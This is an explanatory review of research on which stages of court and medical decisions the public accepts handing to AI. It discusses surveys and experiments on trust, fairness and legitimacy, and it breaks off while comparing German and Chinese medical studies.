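# Which stages of a decision people accept handing to AI, and why

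## What are the stages of a decision, and what does it mean to accept AI at one of them?

Courts, hospitals and public offices make decisions about individual people, and many of them now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of the work. Judges in the US state of Wisconsin, for instance, use algorithms to arrive at recommended criminal sentences (Barysė and Sarel, 2023, *Algorithms in the court*). Psychologists and legal scholars have run many surveys and experiments on which uses people accept, and their results conflict. *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) lists studies in which people rated a human judge as fairer than an algorithmic one, and others in which people preferred the algorithm, for example in university admissions. Some of the conflict probably arises because "using AI" can mean anything from sorting a court's incoming post to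 deciding whether someone goes to prison.

Most decisions have several stages. Someone sorts the incoming cases, collects the facts, works out what they mean, proposes an outcome, settles the case and carries out the decision. AI can be used at any of these stages, and a person who is happy for software to collect documents may object strongly to it deciding the case. Whether people accept a system is also separate from how well it works. They may welcome one that makes serious errors, or reject one that makes fewer mistakes than the official it replaces. We therefore cannot tell from an opinion survey whether a system is safe or fair, or from an audit of error rates whether people will accept it.

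### The four-stage scheme

The usual way of dividing up a decision comes from engineering. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) describes four stages, with the aim of giving designers an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. Information acquisition means gathering, filtering and prioritizing data. Information analysis means interpreting the data and drawing inferences or predictions from it. Decision selection means ranking the possible courses of action and choosing one. Implementation means carrying out the choice, which in an office often means writing a document and sending it.

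The table translates the scheme into the ordinary work of a court, a hospital and a benefits office.

| Stage | Place in the four-stage scheme | Court | Hospital | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Information acquisition | Sort new filings by type and urgency | Decide who in the emergency department sees a doctor first | Mark claims as urgent, routine or suspicious |
| Fact-finding | Information acquisition | Collect statements, evidence and case law | Take the patient's history, order tests and scans | Collect wage records and medical reports |
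| Analysis | Information analysis | Apply the law to the facts, estimate the risk of reoffending | Read the scan, estimate the chance of disease | Work out income and capacity for work |
| Recommendation | Decision selection | Propose a ruling or a sentence | Propose a treatment | Propose an award or a refusal |
| Final decision | Decision selection | The judge gives judgment | Doctor and patient settle on a treatment | The official grants or refuses the claim |
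| Implementation | Implementation | Write up, issue and enforce the judgment | Prescribe the drug or operate | Send the letter, start or stop payments |

Triage, the sorting of cases before anyone decides them, fits the scheme only loosely. It belongs under information acquisition because it resembles filtering and prioritising, but for the patient at the back of the queue it is itself a small decision. The scheme also groups recommendations with final decisions. To an engineer, software that ranks the options and software that picks one differ only in how much they automate. In law the difference is much larger, because the final decision binds the person concerned, unlike a recommendation, which binds nobody.

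### One claim from start to finish

A system can affect people a good deal without deciding their claims. Suppose a warehouse worker injures her back and claims a disability benefit. At triage, software compares her form with thousands of others. It may move her up the queue because she has no other income, or set her claim aside for a fraud check. SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection system that collected large amounts of personal data, did this kind of work. According to Barysė and Sarel, the District Court of The Hague ruled that it violated the right to privacy.

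Fact-finding comes next. The software requests her wage records and a report from her surgeon. The degree of automation begins to matter at this stage, that is, how much of the work the machine does and how much a person still sees, checks or can change. Barysė and Sarel, who adapted the four stages to courts, define five levels of automation for each stage, from manual to full. At a low level of information acquisition, the computer gathers the material, displays it and offers filters. At an intermediate level, it also highlights what is relevant. At a high level, it filters and prioritises the material that the human sees. At full automation, it gathers and ranks the data and displays nothing.

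In the analysis stage, the software estimates how many hours a week the claimant could still work. An official may interpret that estimate, receive a finished interpretation, or never see the estimate. The software then recommends refusal on the ground that she could manage a desk job. It may attach its reasons or simply put "refuse" at the top of a short list. The official reads the file, or only its first page, and makes the final decision by signing it. At the implementation stage, the letter may wait for the official's approval, go out unless somebody vetoes it within a set time, or go out at once with a chance to reverse it afterwards, while under full automation nobody can step in.

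Suppose that, at the fact-finding stage, the software ranked a physiotherapist's report so low that the official never opened it. A human still made the final decision, but the software had largely determined the outcome before the official saw the case. People who tell a survey that they approve of AI "for gathering information" may not have this in mind.

### Which stage, and how much of it

Which stage of a decision a machine enters is separate from how much of that stage it takes over. Slides from NASA illustrate this with a cockpit display. When the task is to assess the situation, a display of all nearby aircraft leaves most of the thinking to the pilot, while a display of only the most likely threat does much of it for the pilot. When the task is to decide and act, a system can do anything from offering possibilities to making the decision itself and calling out "climb climb!!"

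Studies of public opinion often mix the effect of which stage is automated with the effect of how much it is automated. Researchers who ask people to compare a human judge with an algorithmic judge change every stage at once, from no automation to full automation. If respondents rate the algorithm lower, they may dislike a machine passing sentence, or they may dislike having no person involved at any stage. Researchers cannot tell which from the answers. With six stages and five levels of automation at each, a complete test would have to cover 5⁶ = 15,625 versions of a single procedure, and any one study covers only a handful.

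Researchers who study how operators work with machines have doubts about the scheme. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with a colleague's criticism that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, so that predictions fail to match real-life observations. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves warned that automation changes human activity rather than just replacing it. An official who used to read files and now checks flags has a different job, even if the stage has the same name. These objections mainly concern using the scheme to predict how well people and machines perform together. Using it to place survey questions is less demanding, but questions that include a watchful human reviewer may describe someone few offices actually employ.

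### Fairness, legitimacy, trust and compliance

"Acceptance" is a loose word too, and researchers measure at least four things under it.

Procedural fairness is how fair people find the way an authority reaches a decision, apart from the outcome. The psychologist Tom Tyler, in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, divides it into the fairness of decision-making, which includes neutrality and "voice" (a chance to tell one's side), and the fairness of interpersonal treatment, which includes respect and whether the authority seems trustworthy. Distributive fairness is the fairness of the outcome itself.

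Perceived legitimacy is the belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide and that its decisions should be followed. Tyler (2006), in *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation*, defined legitimacy as a property that leads people to believe an authority is "appropriate, proper, and just", so that they feel they ought to defer to it. *Legitimacy, trust and legal cynicism*, a review of concepts from the debate about policing, distinguishes this belief from legitimation, which concerns the criteria people use to judge an authority. Procedural fairness is one such criterion. Someone can find a procedure fair and still think that the body running it had no right to decide.

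Trust is the expectation that a decision-maker will be competent and mean well. In *Carving up concepts*, Jackson and Gau (2015) set out to separate trust from legitimacy in public attitudes towards legal authority. Scholars still dispute whether "trust in courts" can measure legitimacy, according to *Trust in the (Measures of Legitimacy of) Courts* (2026). In that literature, judicial legitimacy means goodwill that lasts through unpopular decisions, whereas a trust rating may partly reflect what people thought of the latest ruling.

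Finally, willingness to comply is what people say they would do after a decision, such as paying a fine or not contesting a refusal. This may differ from what they actually do.

The worker with the injured back could hold almost any mix of these views. She may trust the software to add up her wages more reliably than a tired clerk would, and also think that only a public official has the right to refuse her. She may find the procedure unfair, since nobody asked her how long she can stand, yet leave the refusal unchallenged because she cannot face an appeal. A researcher who measured only her compliance would count her as content. Small differences in wording also change what a study measures. Barysė and Sarel asked which level of automation would best ensure the fairest verdict, but they note that this is not a direct question about procedural fairness.

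### Control over the process and control over the decision

Much of this research draws on procedural justice theory, which the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker developed in the 1970s. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, describes it in detail. Thibaut and Walker distinguished two kinds of control that the parties to a dispute may have. Decision control is the power to dictate the outcome, and process control is the power to develop and select the information on which the decision will rest. In an inquisitorial procedure, typical of continental Europe, the court holds both. In an adversarial procedure, typical of the United States and England, the court keeps decision control, and the parties investigate and present the evidence.

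Thibaut and Walker's group then studied which arrangement people want. LaTour, Houlden and colleagues (1976), in *Procedure*, gave 256 students in North Carolina and Hamburg twelve model procedures, ranging from total control by the decision-maker to total control by the disputants. Undergraduates played the disputants, and law students played the judges and other third parties. The team expected people to prefer procedures that left the evidence to the disputants and the decision to a third party, as earlier experiments had suggested. In one of those experiments, participants liked the adversarial procedure best and bargaining, where the parties keep all the control, least. They wanted somebody else to decide their case after hearing what they had chosen to present. The preference is not universal. Sevier cites a study in which Dutch participants preferred the inquisitorial system and thought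 it fairer.

The benefits claimant never had decision control, so she loses none when AI replaces the official. She does lose process control if software assembles her file and gives her no way to add to it. If control were all that mattered, people would object to AI most in fact-finding and hardly at all in the final decision.

Another part of the same theory points in the opposite direction. Thibaut and Walker held that some disputes are mainly about truth and others mainly about justice, meaning who gets what, and that a central investigator suits disputes about truth. Sevier tested this on the public in three experiments. Participants saw the liability phase of a trial as mainly about truth and the punishment phase as mainly about justice, and they were more willing to regard a tribunal as legitimate when its procedure matched the purpose of the dispute. Sevier compared adversarial with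 inquisitorial procedures, not people with machines. Still, if people think software is good at establishing facts, the finding suggests that they will tolerate it early in a case and resist it later.

Tyler added a theory of legitimacy to Thibaut and Walker's work. He argues that people who feel fairly treated come to see the authority as legitimate, and then follow its decisions out of a sense of obligation, even those that go against them. Tyler and Sevier (2014), in *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?*, found that views about procedural justice had a strong direct influence on the legitimacy of courts. Most of that influence came from whether people thought judges were trustworthy and concerned about the public, and less came from voice or neutrality. It is unclear how AI would fare by this standard. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach observe that people might see an algorithm as neutral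 and free of personal bias, but might equally feel that a program that treats their case as a data point denies them human dignity.

Eyal and Fu (2025), in *The Work of Legitimacy*, criticize Tyler's account, in which fairness leads to legitimacy and legitimacy to compliance. They call it tautological because it explains the belief that a system is legitimate by the belief that it is fair, and they regard these as nearly the same belief. They also point out that the same person may obey a command out of conviction on one occasion and for different reasons on the next, so obedience does not show what someone believes. They prefer to study how staff keep rules defensible, for example by clarifying ambiguities and granting exemptions. *Public perceptions of the legitimacy of the law and legal authorities*, a study from the Caribbean, notes that most of the research comes from a handful of developed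 nations and that the few tests elsewhere gave mixed results. Even if people rate an AI official as less fair than a human one, separate evidence is needed to show that they will disobey it.

### How the experiments work

Many of the studies are vignette experiments, in which researchers write a short description of a case, vary one or a few of its features at random, and ask participants to judge the version they read. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach described three public tasks: predicting crime for the police, admitting pupils to schools and matching refugees with municipalities. In one version a human decided, and in another an algorithm did. Two further versions described hybrid decisions, in which AI does part of the work and a person formally decides. In one of these the algorithm only supplied additional information, and in the other the human mostly relied on the algorithm. Participants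 did not learn how any case turned out, so their ratings concerned the procedure. Because participants were assigned versions at random, a difference between the groups' average ratings reflects the difference in the text, apart from sampling error. These experiments are limited because participants judge a written description and have nothing at stake.

A conjoint experiment varies many features at once. Participants might choose between two benefits procedures that differ at random in who decides, how long a claim takes, how often errors occur and whether claimants can appeal. From thousands of such choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature affects people's choices. If people chose procedures with a human final decision 58% of the time and those with an AI final decision 42% of the time, having a human decide would raise a procedure's chance of being chosen by 16 percentage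 points, averaged over the other features. This would not mean that 58% of people prefer a human. The 16-point difference might also shrink or grow if the researchers had offered, say, much longer waiting times.

Vignette studies often report ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. Suppose a human official averages 4.9 for fairness and an AI system 4.1. The difference of 0.8 is the human-AI fairness gap. Comparing the gap with the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average, shows how large it is. If that is 1.6, the gap is half a standard deviation. If the answers also follow a bell curve, a random person who rated the human would give a higher score than a random person who rated the AI about 64 times in 100, so the two groups' ratings overlap a lot. Both averages are above the scale's midpoint of 4, so participants on average rated the AI as less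 fair than the official, but not as unfair. A statistically significant gap can still be small. With 2,000 people in each group, a gap of just 0.1 would pass the usual significance test, although it is equivalent to one person in ten moving their answer by one point.

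## In courts, which stages do people accept handing to AI?

Most people accept software that translates, transcribes or explains things for a court, and very few want it to decide cases without a judge. Their views on the stages in between, weighing the material and drafting a ruling, are less clear because researchers have described those stages in very different ways.

### A survey of four stages

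Barysė and Sarel surveyed 269 people in Lithuania in May and June 2021, using their scheme of four stages and five levels of automation. For each stage, respondents picked the level they thought would best ensure the fairest verdict in most cases. "Implementation" here meant writing the judgment with its reasons. The survey had no separate question about triage.

The researchers used a convenience sample, meaning whoever they could reach. They recruited through a legal news site, emails to university scholars, Facebook groups and a university for older people, and asked lawyers and judges to pass the invitation on. Of the respondents, 53 were lawyers and 143 had been in court in some role, so the averages may not hold for Lithuania as a whole. The comparison between stages is more reliable because the same people answered for all four.

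| Level of automation chosen | Information acquisition | Information analysis | Decision selection | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 9.7% | 14.1% | 15.6% | 17.8% |
| Low | 20.1% | 48.7% | 48.7% | 45.7% |
| Intermediate | 39.4% | 19.3% | 21.2% | 16.7% |
| High | 27.1% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 16.7% |
| Full | 1.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| "This stage is not relevant" | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
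| Average level (manual = 1, full = 5) | 2.91 | 2.41 | 2.36 | 2.39 |

The most common choice was an intermediate level of automation for information acquisition and a low level for every later stage. Hardly anyone chose full automation for any stage, but few people wanted a wholly manual court. Even for selecting the decision, 84% gave the program some role.

Barysė and Sarel then used a regression to estimate how much the chosen level changed from stage to stage. Respondents chose a level 0.50 lower for analysis than for information acquisition, 0.56 lower for selection and 0.52 lower for implementation. If the stage made no difference, gaps this large would turn up less than once in a thousand surveys. The estimates barely changed when the researchers accounted for age, gender, profession and attitudes to technology. The three later stages did not differ reliably from one another, so reluctance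 rose after information acquisition but did not reliably increase as the final decision came closer.

This surprised the researchers, who thought people would trust an algorithm more with analysis, which seems more technical. They suggest that respondents are familiar with automated searching from everyday search engines. Respondents may also suspect that judges form an opinion first and then look for material that supports it, and that a program would gather material more neutrally. The survey tested neither explanation.

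Lawyers chose much the same levels as everyone else, except for implementation, where their preferred level fell by a further 0.29. Barysė and Sarel suggest that lawyers may know from experience what a human judge contributes, or may be protecting the income they earn by writing arguments for judges to read. The difference could also be due to chance, since there were only 53 lawyers and only one of three such comparisons was statistically significant at the 5% level.

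The half-level gap between stages is modest compared with the differences between people. The stage alone accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers, and adding personal characteristics and attitudes raises that to 26%. Other things being equal, someone who scored three points higher on the seven-point scale of trust in legal technology chose levels about 0.57 higher, which is as large as the difference between collecting information and selecting the decision.

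### What the options asked people to give up

The levels had the same names at every stage, but the descriptions that respondents read gave the program different amounts of work. At the "intermediate" level of information acquisition, the program searched by keyword and highlighted the most relevant material, and the judge still had to select what to use. An ordinary legal database does roughly that. At the same level of analysis, the program analysed and interpreted the material, and the judge adjusted the result only if necessary. For decision selection, the judge evaluated the alternatives only if necessary. For implementation, the program wrote the judgment and the judge had a limited time to reject it.

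Respondents may have moved down a level at the later stages simply to keep the judge in the same role. Regrouping the answers supports this. We can count everyone whose choice left the main judgement with the judge, whether that meant selecting the material, interpreting it, weighing the alternatives or settling the text. This group includes the manual, low and intermediate options for information acquisition, but only manual and low for the later stages. The shares are then 69%, 63%, 64% and 64%, so most of the difference between the stages disappears. This is only one way to regroup the answers, and it is easy to find a pattern after seeing the data. But it fits a simpler account, in which about two-thirds of respondents wanted the judge to make the main judgement at every stage, with a program helping.

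Barysė and Sarel suggest that judges who want to keep public support might use technology more freely early in a case and avoid it later. If the regrouping is right, though, a judge who let software choose the relevant precedents would lose about as much public support as one who let it interpret them.

The near-total rejection of full automation is also hard to interpret. At every stage, the "full" option hid the program's work from the judge, and for implementation it also had the program make the decision. Respondents never saw an option in which a program did all the work of a stage and then showed the judge everything, so we can't infer much about how many would accept that from the 1–2% who chose full automation.

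The information stage was also narrower than its name. The survey's introduction to that stage mentioned legislation, decisions in similar cases and legal arguments. This is legal research, which excludes most of what a claimant would call the facts, such as witness statements or medical reports. Thibaut and Walker's theory implies that people will resist losing control over the evidence. The survey hardly tests this, because litigants never controlled the judge's search for precedents.

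The published English translation of the questions has two smaller problems. At the high level for decision selection, the judge both receives explanations and is denied them. The question put to respondents is which option would best provide "a final solution", with no mention of fairness. The wording that Lithuanian respondents read may have been clearer.

Finally, respondents answered about eighteen months before ChatGPT was released. Lithuanian judges used no AI directly at the time, and respondents knew little about legal technology, scoring 1.8 out of 5 on average. Nearly all of them had to imagine a program that writes a reasoned judgment. Even so, 81% chose a level at which the program would draft the judgment, usually one that left the judge free to edit the draft or write another.

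### Polls on separate court tasks

*The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* (2026) allows a fairer comparison because it used the same scale for 17 tasks, most of them outside the courts. Participants said how much a human or an AI should be involved in each. Preferred AI involvement was highest for searching for information, at 67%, and lowest for delivering a court judgment, at 22%. The share who wanted no AI at all was 2% for searching and 24% for judgments.

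This gap is far larger than the half-level gap in Lithuania, and differently worded options cannot explain it. But the two tasks differ in stakes and familiarity as well as stage. People search for information every day, usually with little at stake, whereas a judgment may send someone to prison. About three-quarters of participants accepted some AI involvement in a court judgment, as did most of the Lithuanians.

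American polls give more detail on routine court work. In the National Center for State Courts' *State of the State Courts 2024* (2024), 71% of respondents thought courts should use AI to put legal jargon into plain language. Support was 64% for translating court documents, 64% for transcribing recordings of proceedings and 63% for a chatbot that answers common questions. These tasks help people follow a case or help the court keep a record, and none of them involves deciding who should win. They can still affect the result, because a mistranslated document may mislead a judge as badly as a poor analysis.

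A year later, opinion of AI in courts seemed much worse. In the center's 2025 poll of 1,000 registered voters, 51% thought AI would do courts more harm than good and 31% thought it would help them work faster and more efficiently, according to Court News Ohio's *State Courts Top List of Trusted Government Institutions, Poll Finds*. 2Civility's *NCSC Survey Finds Public Trust in State Courts Remains Strong* reports that the other 18% did not know. Opinion may have worsened after news reports of invented citations in legal filings, but the questions had also changed. In 2024 the pollsters asked whether courts should offer a specific, useful service, whereas in 2025 they asked about AI in courts as a whole and mentioned mistakes and loss of trust in the negative answer. Someone could support AI translation and still expect AI to harm the courts, so the two results do not show that support for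 any particular task fell.

Drafting a ruling falls between these services and the final decision, and there is little polling on it. *Survey Finds 73 Percent of Californians Unaware Courts Use AI*, a press release carried by KOTA Radio, describes an online survey of 400 people in California, where some courts use software to summarise filings and draft tentative rulings. When asked to imagine this in a lawsuit involving their own business, 64% said they would be uncomfortable. This is hard to compare with the Lithuanian result, which it seems to contradict, because the Californians were not offered alternatives or assured that the judge could rewrite the draft. The question also combined summarising with drafting, so we cannot tell which of them people disliked. A single small poll from a press release is also weak evidence.

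Judges' own use of AI follows a similar order. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Rodriguez, Subrahmanian and Tao, 2026) surveyed a random sample of US federal judges. Of these, 30% had used AI for legal research, 15.5% for reviewing documents and 7.3% for summarising text or audio (LawSites, *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work*, 2026). For later stages, 1.8% had used it to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in a case, and 1.8% to make decisions (Practice Source, *Lawsites Report*). The percentages imply about 110 respondents, so 1.8% is two judges. Use also does not necessarily reflect approval, since a judge may avoid AI drafting because of court rules or fear of embarrassment, and may use AI research because a familiar legal database now includes it.

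### Bail, sentences and divorces

Several experiments focus on the final decision and vary either the kind of case or how much the judge relies on AI. For *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) recruited 1,800 people in the United States, with equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and White participants. Half read about a bail decision, which determines whether a defendant goes free before trial, and half read about a sentencing decision. Depending on the version, the judge relied on expertise alone, on expertise combined with an AI tool, or fully on the tool.

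On a five-point scale, legitimacy averaged 3.32 for expertise alone, 3.24 for the combination and 3.14 for full reliance on AI. Procedural justice followed the same order, at 3.44, 3.35 and 3.21. Each measure was about 0.4 standard deviations lower for full reliance on AI than for expertise alone. The scales probably understate the reaction, because most items were about judges in general, such as whether they are fair and impartial, and one short story is unlikely to change that opinion much.

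Fine and colleagues also asked participants to choose words that fitted the story, then added a point for each positive word and subtracted one for each negative word. The expert judge scored 7.20, the judge who combined expertise with AI 5.59, and the judge who relied fully on AI 1.41. The score fell most when the judge stopped using their own expertise, although a human judge formally made the decision in all three versions.

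The type of decision mattered less. On the word measure, the judge who relied fully on AI did worse in sentencing (0.81) than in bail (2.08), but AI use affected legitimacy about equally in both. This report treats both bail and sentencing as final decisions, so the experiment compares two rulings of different weight, not an early stage with a late one.

The legitimacy ratings give little support to Fine and colleagues' conclusion that Black participants were more open to AI-assisted decisions, perhaps because they hoped AI would limit biased discretion. Black participants rated judges slightly higher overall (3.30, against 3.21 for White and 3.19 for Hispanic participants), but that average includes judges who used no AI. The drop in ratings when judges used AI did not differ reliably between the groups. When the judge combined AI with expertise, the three groups' fairness ratings were almost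 identical.

The exception is the judge who relied fully on AI. For sentencing, Black participants rated this judge 3.49 on procedural justice, well above White (3.21) and Hispanic participants (3.09). For bail, they gave a rating of 3.09, the lowest of the three groups. A wish to curb judges' discretion cannot easily explain this reversal, because it should also apply to bail. Each average comes from only about 100 people, so the result should be replicated before anyone bases policy on it.

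Participants who thought that judges trusted AI tended to trust it more themselves. For each extra point of trust in AI that participants attributed to judges, their own trust was 0.38 points higher among White participants and about 0.65 points higher among Black participants. Fine and colleagues describe this as judges influencing the public. But they didn't vary what participants heard about judges' opinions, and people who like AI may just assume that judges like it too.

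*Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* (Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues, 2022) tested replacing the judge altogether. In two experiments, 1,822 Americans imagined that they were getting divorced and that either an experienced local judge or a fully automated system would resolve the case. On a nine-point trust scale, which combined fairness, lack of bias, predictability and trustworthiness, the judge scored about 6.6 and the algorithm about 5.7 in both experiments. Participants expected the algorithm to be faster and cheaper, but they were still much less willing to bring their case before it, by about one standard deviation. On an eleven-point scale, willingness was 5.6 for the algorithm and 8.4 for the judge in the first experiment, and 5.4 and 8.3 in the second.

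The researchers also varied the divorce case. Participants read about a simple case in which the couple shared everything equally, one with technical complications, such as a mortgage and an inheritance, or one with emotional complications, such as the partner's mental health problems. Participants trusted the algorithm less in the emotional case than in the simple one, but technical complications made no clear difference. In the second experiment, they trusted the human judge less when the case had either kind of complication. So the algorithm compared best with the judge when the complications were technical.

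These effects are small. The interaction between the type of judge and the type of case explained about 1% of the variation in trust in the first experiment and half that in the second, and it did not appear in people's willingness to go to court. Participants disliked the automated judge in a simple divorce nearly as much as in a painful one. *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI* (2026) places more emphasis on the type of case. It found in two samples that acceptance of AI adjudication varied with whether a dispute was interpersonal or institutional. Courts could use such results to choose where to try automated rulings first, but Yalcin and colleagues' figures suggest that many people would be unwilling to bring even easy cases to an automated judge.

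### A recommendation to the person who decides

People seem to respond quite differently when AI only advises and they make the decision themselves. In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) asked Japanese adults to act as jurors and sentence a defendant for murder. Japan has a lay judge system in which citizens and professional judges decide verdicts and sentences together. Participants read that a veteran judge and an AI trained on past rulings disagreed about the sentence, although both knew the same facts. The judge recommended prison and the AI a suspended sentence for half of the participants, and the reverse for the other half.

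The facts of the case also varied. In the first experiment, a woman had strangled her husband either after regular domestic violence or because she was fed up with him and his chronic illness. In the second, a man had killed his mother either because she was terminally ill and wanted to die or because he resented her pressure to leave the house. Watamura and colleagues predicted that participants would side with the human judge in the sympathetic cases, which seem to call for an understanding of feelings.

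They found no such preference. On a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison), the sympathetic facts lowered the average answer from 5.20 to 3.43 in the first experiment and from 5.98 to 3.64 in the second. Whether the judge or the AI had recommended prison made no significant difference in either experiment, and it mattered no more in sympathetic cases than in others.

A non-significant result can mean that a study was too imprecise. Xie (2026), in *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, therefore reanalysed the data to check whether the difference was small enough to ignore, setting the limit at a fifth of a standard deviation. The test ruled out a larger difference in the first experiment but narrowly failed to do so in the second, so a small effect remains possible there. Any such effect would favour the AI, since participants gave slightly more lenient answers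 when the recommendation for leniency came from the AI.

More than half of the participants in each experiment failed at least one attention check, leaving 787 and 860 people for the main analysis. Xie also found no significant difference between judge and AI in the full samples, so the exclusions probably did not create the result. The lack of a group that decided without advice is a more serious problem. Without one, we cannot tell from Watamura and colleagues' data whether participants gave the judge and the AI equal weight or ignored both and looked only at the facts.

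The participants' roles are a more plausible reason for the contrast with Yalcin and colleagues than the type of case. Yalcin and colleagues' participants imagined an algorithm ruling on their own divorce, while the mock jurors in Japan could disregard the algorithm's advice and had nothing to lose themselves, and the Japanese study did not ask for a defendant's view. The type of case, murder in the Japanese study and divorce in the other, is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people rated algorithmic decisions as less fair in bail and manslaughter cases as well as in a consumer dispute (summarised in Raftery, 2023).

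## In medicine, which stages do patients accept handing to AI?

In most medical studies people answer as patients, so the decision concerns their own body, whereas the Japanese mock jurors were sentencing a stranger. Patients still accept a good deal of AI. Most are content for software to mark up a scan or give their doctor a second opinion, but very few want it to diagnose them alone. Triage is an exception to this order, because it comes before diagnosis, yet patients in several studies liked AI less there, perhaps because triage software can keep some cases from ever reaching a doctor.

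### Pointing things out and suggesting a diagnosis

The clearest evidence comes from two experiments in Germany, reported in Schaffernak (2026), *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*. Participants, 489 in one experiment and 570 in the other, imagined four visits to an eye doctor: a diabetes screening, an emergency with a detached retina, a check for future disease risk and a glaucoma follow-up. The physician always made the final diagnosis. In one version the physician used no AI, in another the AI highlighted features in retinal images, and in a third it also suggested a preliminary diagnosis for the physician to review. Each participant read all four visits in the same version, so nobody could compare a doctor who used AI with one who did not.

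The second experiment also varied when the physician used the AI. Some participants read that the physician looked at the images and the AI's output together. Others read that the physician examined the images and gave an assessment before turning to the AI. The table shows average trust in the medical decisions on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What the physician used | First experiment | Second experiment |
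|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.28 | 5.17 |
| AI highlights features, seen together with the images | 5.37 | 5.51 |
| AI highlights features, seen after the physician's own assessment | not tested | 5.54 |
| AI also suggests a diagnosis, seen together with the images | 5.00 | 4.87 |
| AI also suggests a diagnosis, seen after the physician's own assessment | not tested | 5.35 |

In the first experiment, participants trusted the decisions 0.37 points less (roughly 0.4 standard deviations) when the AI also suggested a diagnosis. Highlighting alone made no reliable difference compared with a doctor who used no AI. In the second experiment, highlighting alone raised trust by about a third of a point, so at least some patients see a doctor with this kind of software as better equipped. Trust again fell below the level for no AI, by 0.30 points, when the physician immediately saw a diagnosis suggested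 by the AI.

When the physician judged first, trust in decisions with an AI diagnosis rose to 5.35, which was not reliably different from trust in decisions with highlighting or with no AI. The remaining gap between AI diagnosis and highlighting was 0.19. Participants in the first experiment had proposed this order when Schaffernak asked what would increase their trust. Many feared that a tired or hurried doctor would repeat the software's answer, and they wanted the AI as an independent second opinion.

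It is less certain that the order itself reassured people. In the versions where the physician judged first, the patient also heard that judgement before the AI was involved. Patients may have valued hearing a diagnosis from a person, regardless of whether the doctor or the AI judged first. A version in which the doctor silently reached a view before opening the AI's report would separate the two explanations. The difference matters in practice because reading every image twice uses some of the time hospitals hope to save with AI, while talking to the patient first might take very little.

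Patients' stated willingness to follow the doctor's advice varied less than their trust. In the first experiment, it did not differ reliably between the versions. In the second, it was lowest for a diagnosis seen straight away (5.38), but not reliably lower than with no AI (5.54). Schaffernak points out that every visit ended with a worrying finding that called for action, so participants may have been willing to follow the advice to be on the safe side. People might be harder to persuade that nothing was wrong if an AI had helped reach that conclusion.

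Participants were 25 years old on average, around 70% were women, and most were employees studying part-time. Few people of that age have glaucoma. Schaffernak excluded a third of the respondents in the second experiment, most because they misremembered how the doctor had used the AI. The results for trust held when the analysis included the excluded respondents, so the exclusions probably matter less than the narrow sample.

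### From sorting records to making the decision

In China, people were less willing to stay with a doctor who used AI, even for clerical work. In *More AI, Less Care-Seeking*, Jiang, Hou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,790 people to read one of seven versions of a visit to a family doctor about a persistent headache. The doctor had 15 years of experience in every version. Some participants read about a general-purpose language model such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek, and others about a model made for medicine. All participants rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to stay with the doctor.

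| Role of the AI | What Dr Zhang tells the patient | General model | Medical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Will rely only on experience and manual review | 5.94 (one group, no model) | |
| Low: sorts records (general) or highlights abnormal values (medical) | Will make the decision | 5.24 | 5.58 |
| Medium: analyses and advises | The suggestion makes sense but needs confirming | 5.19 | 5.38 |
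| High: decides | Will follow the AI's plan completely | 4.16 | 4.66 |

With the general model, patients' willingness in this experiment fell by 0.70 points, about half a standard deviation, when the AI sorted the records. It barely changed when the AI went from sorting records to proposing a diagnosis and plan for the doctor to check, then fell by another 1.03 points when the AI made the decision.

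The published article gives two different sets of figures for this decline. In the text, low, medium and high involvement lowered willingness by 0.68, 1.05 and 1.27 points, a fairly even decline. In the main results table, the reductions are 0.54, 0.67 and 1.54 points, so willingness drops only slightly from low to medium involvement and much more from medium to high. The group averages match the table, so its figures are more believable.

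The cause of the drop is harder to identify because Dr Zhang's behaviour changed along with the AI's role. The doctor insists on checking the AI's suggestion at the medium level, but gives up judging altogether at the high level and says so. Participants rated their willingness to stay with the doctor, and many people would consider leaving a doctor who announced that someone else's plan was good enough. Jiang and colleagues concede that physicians rarely tell patients they are relying completely on AI. A further version in which Dr Zhang followed a human specialist's plan just as blindly would show how much of the loss came from the use of AI and how much from the doctor's deference.

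The label "medical" helped by 0.34 points at the low level and 0.50 at the high level. The 0.19-point advantage at the medium level could be due to chance, and a formal test showed no sign that the label's effect differed between levels. The two models at the low level also did slightly different work, so part of the 0.34-point advantage may come from the task.

The sample limits how far the averages can be generalized to China as a whole. Respondents came from all 31 provinces of the mainland, but Jiang and colleagues recruited them by snowball sampling, posting a link on community notice boards and online forums that respondents then passed on to people they knew. The average respondent was 30 years old, two-thirds were women, and 83% had at least a bachelor's degree. The sample included few older and less educated patients, who may depend more on a family doctor. The comparison between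 versions is more reliable because respondents were randomly assigned, although friends who forwarded the link to each other could have discussed the versions before answering.

### Why the two studies disagree about early-stage AI

The most similar conditions in the German and Chinese experiments used AI to highlight things for the doctor. In Germany, this left trust unchanged or raised it. In China, where a medical model highlighted abnormal values, willingness to stay was 0.36 points lower than with no AI.

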